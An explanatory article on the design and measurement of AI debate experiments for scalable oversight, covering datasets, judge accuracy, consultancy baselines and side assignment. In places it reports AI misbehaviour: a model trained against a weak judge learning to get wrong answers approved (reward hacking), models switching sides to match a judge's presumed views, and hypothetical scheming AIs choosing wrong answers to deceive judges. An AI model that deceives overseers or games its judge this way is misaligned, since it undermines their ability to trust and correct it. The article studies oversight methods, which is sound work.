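# How AI debate experiments are designed and measured

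## What a debate experiment consists of

An AI debate experiment tests whether an argument between two well-informed debaters helps a less informed judge answer a question correctly. In most designs, each debater defends one of two answers. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer, and the researchers, who know the correct answers, count how often the judge is right. People or language models can serve as debaters or judges. The aim is to learn whether people, or weaker AI models, could use debate to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do.

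### The supervision problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. When raters can't tell good outputs from bad ones, training rewards answers that merely sound right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

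Debate is one proposed answer to that problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. A person can demonstrate some tasks directly. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, may be beyond a person's ability, but the person can still recognise success. Questions are harder still to supervise when the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might a criticism of that criticism.

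Their proposal turns this regress into a game. Two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, because each agent raises only the objection it considers decisive. The debate therefore follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both agents are strong, the end of that path is evidence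 about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about how good the opening move was.

The paper also gives a mathematical version, in which the judge can carry out only quick computations (those that finish in polynomial time). A single agent can convince this judge only of answers that have a quickly checkable proof, and the problems with such answers form the class NP. Two opposed agents who play perfectly can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far larger.

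Perfect play and an unerring judge are strong assumptions. For real debates, the proposal relies on the simpler claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training agents to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. For example, judges might hold on to their existing beliefs or fail to follow the argument.

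The first test in "AI Safety via Debate" used no people or language. Two copies of a search program saw an image of a handwritten digit. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. From six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best. This showed that opposing players can select informative evidence for a limited judge. Later experiments would have to test whether people can judge arguments in words.

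### Known answers and a weaker judge

Debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check, but a researcher has to be able to check the answers to score the judge. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way around this problem, now known as sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality answers with the model's help, and the experts take no part until the end, when they grade the results.

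Bowman and colleagues ran an early version and simplified it by replacing the experts with the answer keys of two existing multiple-choice tests. Participants questioned an unreliable AI assistant in a chat window, and they beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each test because those two people had outscored the model without help (84% and 89%, compared with 57% and 49% for the others). Testing a judge who can already answer the questions shows little about whether the help works.

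Debate experiments have the same two requirements: questions with known answers and a judge who cannot find those answers alone. Researchers commonly meet the second requirement in two ways.

Under **information asymmetry**, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues recommended this as a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge, because the AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks. The gap in knowledge is wide and easy to control. However, a debate may help the judge simply by revealing parts of the source, rather than by helping the judge reason about a hard problem.

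Under **capability asymmetry**, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are more capable than the judge. This is closer to the situation that worries researchers, but the gap in ability is harder to establish and often narrower. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used benchmark rankings to choose debaters stronger than their judges. One judge, GPT-5.2, picked the right statement about 85% of the time before it read any debate, so debate could raise its accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points.

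### One session from question to verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mainly at New York University, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not.

The experimenter chooses a question, its correct answer, and a wrong answer that earlier readers had found tempting. In the 2018 proposal, the agents pick their own answers and may agree. Michael and colleagues instead randomly assigned one answer to each debater, so exactly one of them defends the correct answer. That debater is called the **honest side**, whatever he or she believes.

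The judge reads the question and states a starting probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Next, the judge, the first debater and the second debater take turns. A debater's turn can be up to 750 characters long, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. On each of the judge's turns, the judge updates the probabilities and can question either debater. The judge also decides when to stop, and loses a few points for every extra round. The judge's final probabilities are the verdict, and everyone then learns the correct answer.

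Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories but made many of these choices differently. Their debaters were language models. Each debate had three rounds, both debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, and the transcript could not exceed 900 words. In the basic version, the judge read the finished transcript and could not ask questions. For each argument, the debater model wrote sixteen drafts, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade.

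**Judge accuracy** is the share of sessions in which the judge picks the answer marked correct. The figure means little without a comparison, which is usually **consultancy**. In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions but hears no opposing expert. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has a single source and no independent reason to trust it. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much text as a round of debate. The **protocol gap** is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under the comparison. The experimenter must also decide how many sessions to run and how to account for the same people judging many of them.

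### Two studies and the results since

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in 2023 from 19 participants, mostly members of the university's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues hired judges through an annotation company and gathered 953 human verdicts in their final test phase, along with a larger set from language models.

| Study | Debaters and consultants | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Protocol gap |
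|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | −2 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Khan and colleagues also asked judges to answer with no help at all; people scored 60% and models 48%.

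The second and third rows appear to conflict. In both studies, people judged debates between language models about hidden stories, but only one study found a gap. The models may explain this. Michael and colleagues saw GPT-4 repeat quotations it had already used and supply less than half as much quoted evidence as human debaters did, though they said better prompting might have helped. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and kept the most persuasive of its sixteen drafts. But the two studies also differed in the number of rounds, the length limits and the judge's role. Chance could also explain the difference. The GPT-4 rows are based on 87 debates and 76 consultancies, and if we treat every session as independent, a rough 95% interval for that gap runs from about −15 to +11 points, which would include a true gap of 10.

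In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on the same dataset and found that they did not significantly improve judge accuracy, even with human debaters. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference from their own result largely to design. The earlier judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, could not question the debaters, and saw debates that ended after at most one refutation.

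Results since then have been mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on tasks with an article hidden from the judge, but helped little or not at all on the others. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had people assess claims about COVID-19, and found that debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic responded to a proposed answer, and this form of debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models.

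In the newest large human study, with 507 participants, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate's effect was 16 points when measured as change from the judges' starting beliefs, but 9 points when measured as a protocol gap (the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy), because the debate group had started 10 points lower. Results were less favourable with model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not significant at the 5% level.

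None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained on the judge's verdicts, although training was the purpose of the 2018 proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model this way, on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge graded solutions unaided, the model learned to get wrong answers approved. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. This success depended on a word limit for the critic, because in preliminary runs without one, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length.

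Debate is still at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. A company deciding whether to adopt debate would find studies that disagree. These studies also differ in their questions, debaters, judges, time limits and baselines all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from design choices and how much from debate itself. For that reason, Elasky and colleagues did not try to fully reconcile the earlier findings.

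## Choosing the questions and the wrong answers

Good questions for a debate experiment are hard to find, and so are wrong answers that a debater can defend. How researchers choose both can raise or lower judge accuracy even before the debate begins.

### QuALITY and its filters

The 2023 and 2024 human studies drew their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the dataset to test how well language models understand long documents. It also suits debate, because a judge who hasn't read a story of several thousand words has little basis for choosing an answer.

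Freelance writers read each text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four options. Two groups of annotators then answered the questions. In a timed check, five people per question had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. In an untimed check, three or five people per question read the whole text first. This second group also said whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader would need to answer it, and which wrong answer was the most tempting (the best "distractor").

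The answer marked correct is the one that most annotators chose. Pang and colleagues dropped the roughly 12% of questions that had no majority answer or that most annotators found unclear. Half of the remaining questions form the HARD subset, which most of the timed group got wrong. Writers earned bonuses for questions that the timed group got wrong but the untimed group got right, so they had a reason to make the wrong options tempting.

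Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both started from HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories. This excludes many questions that a keyword search would settle and that an honest debater could win with one obvious quotation. But the filter is imprecise because only five timed readers answered each question. If each reader had a 60% chance of answering correctly by skimming, the question would still count as HARD about a third of the time.

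Next, both studies kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. For 59% of the questions that Michael and colleagues used, "every" meant three people, and for the rest it meant five. The difference matters for arguable questions. Suppose each careful reader has a 60% chance of picking the marked answer. Three readers will all pick it 22% of the time, and five readers only 8% of the time. Khan and colleagues added two safeguards: every untimed annotator had to call the question answerable and unambiguous, and the writer's own answer had to match the majority's. (In the full dataset, the two differ on about 4% of questions.)

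Keeping only clear questions probably raises judge accuracy, because the dishonest side has a better case when careful readers disagree about the answer. Some hard-to-settle questions passed even the strict filters. Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong human verdict in their test phase. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. An unfiltered sample would presumably contain more such cases. A supervisor using debate in practice could not remove them, because the filter depends on people who have already read the source and agreed on the answer.

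The last filter is for how much context a question needs. Michael and colleagues restricted their results to questions that annotators said needed more than a sentence or two of the story. Khan and colleagues used a looser rule, an average context rating of at least 1.5. If the four possible ratings run from 1 to 4, a question could pass even when half of its readers thought a sentence or two was enough. The aim was to avoid questions that a single quotation resolves, which should make the judge's task harder and give the debaters more to argue about. But the filter selects partly at random, because the annotators hardly agreed on how much context a question needed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, had a median of 0.12 for these ratings, compared with 0.71 for the answers.

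Strict filters also leave few usable questions. Khan and colleagues could show human judges only one question per story, because one debate might reveal something useful for another, and they had 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. The final test used 47 of them, each judged by several people, which complicates the statistics.

### From four options to two

A debate between two people has room for two answers, so both studies kept the correct answer and the best distractor, which is the wrong option that untimed annotators named most often. These annotators had all answered the question correctly, but they agreed only weakly on the best distractor (median alpha of 0.21). With three voters, the chosen distractor may have won by a single vote.

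Cutting the options from four to two raises the accuracy of a judge who guesses from 25% to 50%. It also lets the experimenter assign a consultant the wrong answer in exactly half of the sessions, so that the judge can't infer from either protocol which answer is more likely to be right. Some questions don't work with only two options, so Khan and colleagues checked each question by hand for the human experiments and removed those with options such as "all of the above".

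A good distractor keeps the judge uncertain at the start. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with probabilities between 45% and 55%. If the experimenters had picked one of the other wrong options, judges might have rejected it by common sense, and both debate and consultancy would have looked more effective than they were.

A weak distractor can also make the dishonest side give up. Khan and colleagues saw this with general question sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. A wrong answer in mathematics or chemistry is often very hard to defend, and the model assigned to it would concede or point out the errors it had just put into its own solution. The researchers attributed this to training that rewards honesty, and rewriting the prompts did not solve the problem. It was less common with QuALITY, because a long story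 usually contains some quotations that seem to support the distractor. Even with QuALITY, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on a further 3% of questions.

Concessions inflate the judge's accuracy. If the dishonest side always conceded, the judge would score 100%, and researchers would learn nothing about a model that was trying to deceive. The effect on the protocol gap is less obvious. To illustrate it, suppose the dishonest side concedes in a share *c* of the sessions in which it takes part, these sessions are otherwise typical, and the judge is always right after a concession.

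- Every debate has a dishonest side, so judge accuracy rises from *a* to *a* + *c*(1 − *a*).
- Only half of consultancies have one, so accuracy there rises by half of *c*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the judge's accuracy against a dishonest consultant.

In the human sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, *a* was 84% and *d* was 60%. If the dishonest side had conceded 20% of the time, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 87% in debate and from 74% to 78% in consultancy. The gap between the two protocols would have shrunk from 10 points to about 9.

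### Wrong labels and the accuracy ceiling

Some of the answers marked correct are wrong, and this limits the score that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose a share *e* of the questions have the wrong answer marked, and the judge picks the truly correct answer with probability *a* on every question. The judge then scores on a well-labelled question by being right, and on a mislabelled one by being wrong:

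observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

With 7.5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 92.5%. A judge's true accuracy *a* is (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the share of wrong labels. An observed 84% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%, and an observed 74% to about 78%. The true gap is nearly 12 points, but it is measured as 10 because wrong labels multiply every gap between protocols by 1 − 2*e*, here 0.85. Under these assumptions, wrong labels can't create a gap where none exists.

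Michael and colleagues estimated the 7.5% from a survey in which debaters, after each debate, rated how correct the marked answer really was, from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). Debaters chose 3, meaning totally ambiguous, 10% of the time. They chose 2 in 1% of cases and 1 in 2% of cases. If each 3 counts as half a wrong label and each 1 or 2 as a whole one, the total is 8%. These rounded figures put the best possible score at 92%, while Michael and colleagues report about 92.5%. Judges of human debates scored 8.5 points below that reported ceiling. Michael and colleagues had kept only the questions on which the untimed annotators were unanimous, so they expected a higher ceiling than the 89.1% found in a check by Pang and colleagues. That figure is the share of HARD questions on which the majority vote of three fresh readers matched the marked answer.

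The estimate is rough because the raters had just spent a debate defending one of the two answers. The true ceiling may also be higher. The researchers rewarded judges for choosing the answer *marked* correct, and everyone knew how the questions had been written. Debaters and judges who thought the marked answer was wrong could still guess what the question writer had in mind. To the extent that they did, the corrected figures of 90% and 78% are too high.

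The correction also assumes that wrong labels affect both protocols equally. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong labels hurt debate more. Their evidence comes from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks in which automated tests determine whether a solution is correct. They had language models review every task, and the models flagged quality problems in 57% of them. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates including both the start and end dates. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test passed only code that returned nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for approving it.

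In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected tasks, judges who had read a debate approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tasks and tests. If they are right, a debate can lower the judge's score by leading the judge to a better-reasoned verdict, so noisy labels could reverse a gap between protocols as well as shrink it. The QuALITY studies provide only weak evidence of the same pattern. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the errors in human debates and 4% of those in consultancies to a bad question, but these percentages amount to about three debates and one consultancy.

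### Contamination

Anyone can download the Gutenberg stories, so language models were probably trained on many of them, a problem researchers call contamination. This doesn't matter for debaters, who are given the story anyway, but a judge that can recall the story no longer depends on the debaters. Michael and colleagues warned that later work with model judges would face this problem, and it has grown since then. Both studies used parts of QuALITY whose correct answers are public, so newer models may have been trained on the answers as well as the stories.

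Researchers usually check for contamination by giving the judge the question and the two answers without a debate. When Khan and colleagues did this, their model judges scored 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so there was no sign that they remembered the stories. The check could still miss some contamination, because a quotation in the debate transcript might remind a model of a story when the question and answers did not. People scored 60% on the same check. Khan and colleagues thought it unlikely that their human judges had read the stories, most of which date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the 10 points above chance probably reflect good guesses rather than memory.

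Contamination is easier to see in the newer study by Carro and colleagues, who recorded every judge's choice before the debate. On the same claims, people were right 48% of the time and model judges 80% (when the researchers had not instructed the models to hold a particular belief), so questions that are hard enough for people can be too easy for models. The researchers suspect that the relevant facts were in the models' training data.

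### Criticism of QuALITY and the datasets of 2026

Several recent papers question whether hidden stories are a good test. Carro and colleagues point out that reading comprehension is not a particularly complex task. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which supports the worry that debate helps partly by revealing the source. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call the hidden source an artificial barrier. In their view, a judge who can't see a document is a poor stand-in for one who lacks the knowledge to follow the argument.

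Khan and colleagues used hidden stories because debate had worked poorly when all sides saw the same material. In those earlier tests, GPT-4 played every role, and on nine of ten standard benchmarks the judge did worse with a debate than the same model did answering alone with its best prompting method. A judge that already knows enough to answer can ignore the debaters. Hiding the story forces the judge to rely on them, and it let the researchers use the strongest available model as the judge. That was a sensible choice for the models of 2024, but it doesn't show what happens when a judge can see everything and still can't tell who is right.

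Researchers who want to test that situation need questions that are hard for current models, and these are running out. On a saturated benchmark, models answer nearly everything correctly, so a judge has few wrong answers to catch and may not need help catching them. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks in 2026 and found most of them either saturated or noisily labelled. They chose 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, an older dataset reissued with more reliable tests, and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule and producing a grid that matches the hidden answer exactly. The debater models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks on their own. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems but only 13% to 29% of the puzzles.

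In these tasks, one model proposes a solution and its own mistakes serve as the wrong answers, so nobody has to choose distractors. This avoids concessions by debaters who have to defend something absurd, and the errors are the kind a supervisor would really face. However, the experimenter can't control the share of wrong answers, which depends on how good the proposing model is.

Elasky and colleagues also tried mathematics problems with a single final answer, and decided against them. In one pilot debate, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted the crucial step of the argument without checking it. A judge who approved that solution would be scored as correct under the answer key, even though nobody had verified the reasoning.

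Jiang and colleagues took their questions from three expert-level collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They had two models answer each question and kept only the questions that exactly one model got right. Every wrong answer is therefore one that a capable model gave. The judges scored 49.2% on average under standard debate, about the same as guessing between the two answers, and 62.1% under an alternative protocol in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers.

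The debate figure suggests that the results on hidden stories may not carry over to expert questions, but it also depends on how the questions were selected. The selection rule excludes questions that both models answered correctly, so the sample leans towards questions near the limit of the models' ability. It also excludes questions on which both models made the same mistake, which are among the cases where a supervisor most needs help.

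Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions. They wanted claims that are objectively true or false but unfamiliar to most people, because topics on which people hold strong views, such as politics, often have no agreed answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life, exascale computing and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. They took each true statement from a reliable source such as NASA, then wrote a false one of similar length and detail. Their claims were probably less familiar than the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used.

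In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy. The false one is that it never generated any plasma. A model that knows the facts may struggle to defend the false statement, which is the concession problem again. To counter this, the researchers told each debater to argue from a fixed general position, in this case that nobody has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. They expected that without this instruction, models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same answer and express it in different words.

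Because people started close to 50%, the experiment could detect whether a debate corrected judges or misled them. The main weakness is the labels, because the researchers wrote both statements in every pair and no domain expert checked them. The share of wrong labels is therefore unknown, as is the highest score a judge could reach.

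## Who argues for which answer

The experimenter either tells each speaker which of the two answers to argue for (**assigned sides**) or lets the speakers choose (**open sides**). This rule matters most in consultancy, where the judge hears a case for only one answer. A debate between assigned opponents always has one honest and one dishonest side, but in consultancy the share of honest consultants depends entirely on the rule. That share can change judge accuracy by more than 10 points.

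### Random assignment and swapped sides

Michael and colleagues gave each consultant a 50% chance of defending the correct answer. Judge accuracy in their consultancies therefore estimates the unweighted average of accuracy with honest consultants and accuracy with dishonest ones. A judge who believed every consultant would score 100% in the honest sessions and 0% in the dishonest ones, which averages to 50%, the same as a coin toss.

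Random assignment leaves the exact split between honest and dishonest consultancies to chance. Michael and colleagues ran 96 consultancies with human consultants. With that many, chance would usually produce between 38 and 58 honest ones. If judges are right 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones (figures explained below), having 58 honest sessions would raise overall accuracy from 74% with an even split to 77%, without anyone arguing or judging better.

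Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by running every question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. This estimates the same average with less noise, because the honest and dishonest halves contain the same questions. It also shows whether a judge switches answers whenever the consultant does. The method suits model judges, which don't remember earlier sessions. A person who has heard one consultant can't judge the question afresh, so a human study needs a different judge for the second run.

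Debates between different models need a similar control, because a model may look better than it is if it happens to get the easier answer more often. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions, some of which have one side that is much easier to defend. Each pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time, for a total of 12 debates per question.

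In another set of debates, the second speaker could see the first speaker's latest argument, and the researchers let the models take turns choosing a side. This weakened the control because, when two models preferred different answers, each defended its preferred answer no matter which model chose.

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

If the experimenter lets the consultant choose which answer to argue for, the experiment instead measures how well the judge copes with the errors that particular consultant would make. The human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues show how much this difference can matter.

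Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges in 40% of sessions, leaving judges right in the other 60%. Judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, since the average of 60 and 88 is 74. Michael and colleagues don't report the 88%, but the same arithmetic works for their GPT-4 consultants, for which they report both figures. Judges were right 74% of the time with honest GPT-4 consultants and 87% with dishonest ones, an average of about 80%.

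Now suppose the consultants choose their own side, and a share *q* of them choose the correct answer. If the judge's accuracy within each kind of session stays the same, then with human consultants:

judge accuracy = 0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.28*q*

Human debate scored 84%. Consultancy matches that score when *q* is about 86% and exceeds it when *q* is higher. Debate's score doesn't change with *q*, as long as an opponent always argues for the other answer. The table shows the same calculation for the GPT-4 consultants.

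| Consultants who choose the correct answer | Judge accuracy, human consultants | Judge accuracy, GPT-4 consultants | A judge who always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 78% | 70% |
| 86% | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| 90% | 85% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 88% | 74% | 100% |

For GPT-4, the ranking reverses in the opposite direction. Consultancy starts slightly ahead of debate (80% judge accuracy against 78%) but falls behind once the model chooses to argue for the correct answer more than about 69% of the time, because judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer.

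The last column makes consultancy's win somewhat less impressive. By the time human consultancy overtakes debate, a judge could be even more accurate by accepting whatever the consultant says. The extra accuracy comes from a consultant who is usually right, and the judge's supervision reduces it.

These figures are illustrative, and the crossover point could move. With about 48 sessions of each kind, the 88% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. If the true figure were below 84%, human consultancy would never overtake debate. Judges would also presumably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would make them more accurate when it argued for the correct answer and less accurate when it argued for a wrong one.

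A consultant who chooses freely will tend to choose wrongly on hard questions, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers that the consultant model had chosen than against ones the experimenters had assigned, and they suspected that harder questions were the reason. If judges' accuracy against freely chosen wrong answers were 50% instead of 60%, human consultants would have to be right 89% of the time for consultancy to match debate.

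### The case for letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should replace randomly assigned consultancy with a version in which the AI picks its own side. In the proposed training, the AI picks an answer and justifies it, a judge rates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the AI is rewarded for high ratings. After training, the user takes the AI's choice as the final answer.

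Roger wanted the scheme to work even for an AI that is trying to subvert it. Suppose the best available arguments for the correct and incorrect answers would convince the judge to degrees *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>i</sub> respectively, and the AI knows both values. The AI then gets more reward for choosing the correct answer whenever *c*<sub>c</sub> is larger, whatever its private aims, but training pushes it towards the wrong answer when *c*<sub>i</sub> is larger.

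Open consultancy can even beat debate when the AI is unsure what the judge will find most convincing. In one of Roger's toy models, the convincingness of each case varies randomly around an average, which is slightly higher for the correct answer. If the averages are 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, a judge who compares one case for each side will find the correct one more convincing only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the random variation averages out over training, so an AI that can't predict it does best by always arguing for the side with the higher average, which is the correct one.

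Roger also pointed out that assigned speakers have little reason to work a problem through. If the answer depends on a long calculation, half of them would find that the result favours their opponent. Speakers who can choose which answer to defend have a reason to do the calculation first.

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, and 50% that it would on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both predictions assume that the consultant was trained with reinforcement learning against the judge.

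Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, disagreed in a comment on the post. His main objection was that how convincing an argument is depends on what else the judge hears. A clever consultant could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one case might accept either. In a debate, the judge can compare them. Roger's toy model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that presenting the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Khan also saw no reason to expect *c*<sub>c</sub> to be larger in consultancy. On questions where it is smaller, a scheming AI that can choose its answer will choose the wrong one every time, while random assignment forces it to defend the correct answer half the time.

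Kenton and colleagues produced the first large set of results on open sides, without running new sessions. For open consultancy, they asked the consultant model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending the model's own answer as the "protagonist". The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions that everyone could see in full, and 71% of questions with images.

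On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges again did better with consultancy. This is the reversal that the reweighting predicts, since judges in the same experiments had done better with debate on every task when the sides were assigned.

However, overall accuracy hides a difference in the kinds of errors judges made. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges rejected correct choices a little more often but caught far more of the wrong ones. A judge can score well while catching few mistakes. If a consultant is right 88% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are correct, the judge is about 80% accurate but approves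 nine in ten of the consultant's mistakes. This is bad for training, because each approved mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

Roger questioned the open-consultancy results when Kenton and colleagues first posted them. The team then found an error in how it had filtered the sessions, and the corrected plots of July 2024 showed higher judge accuracy for open consultancy. Roger was not surprised that judges failed to catch the consultant's mistakes, because Roger sees open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes and thinks it can't correct a model that believes something false. Roger most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would keep arguing for what it believes, and that can't be tested without training the consultant.

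The side a model chooses to defend can reflect a guess about its audience as well as a belief. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues first recorded which side each of their four models favoured, then described a judge with the opposite outlook and asked the model which side it would like to defend. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but they rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge.

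### A critic that may agree

In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater chose an answer and the opponent had to take the one left. Elasky and colleagues let the opponent choose too. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A critic, which is a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it before the debate. Both then speak in two rounds, and neither can change position. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. If the critic agreed, the two speakers are either both right or both wrong.

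The comparison is open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Neither protocol forces anyone to defend an answer they reject, so a gap in the judge's performance between the two can't come from a consultant struggling to defend an absurd assigned answer. Elasky and colleagues reported the gap in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

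| Task | Debater model | Judge model | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The gain for the largest Qwen model depended partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with that prompt.

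In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. The critic could point to something checkable, such as an input on which the program fails. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate.

Elasky and colleagues traced the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain. Their critics were about as good as their judges, and the judges checked less when a critic took part. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, but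 only 16% to 31% of the time under debate. The researchers drew this explanation from the same five pairings that it explains, so it needs testing on others.

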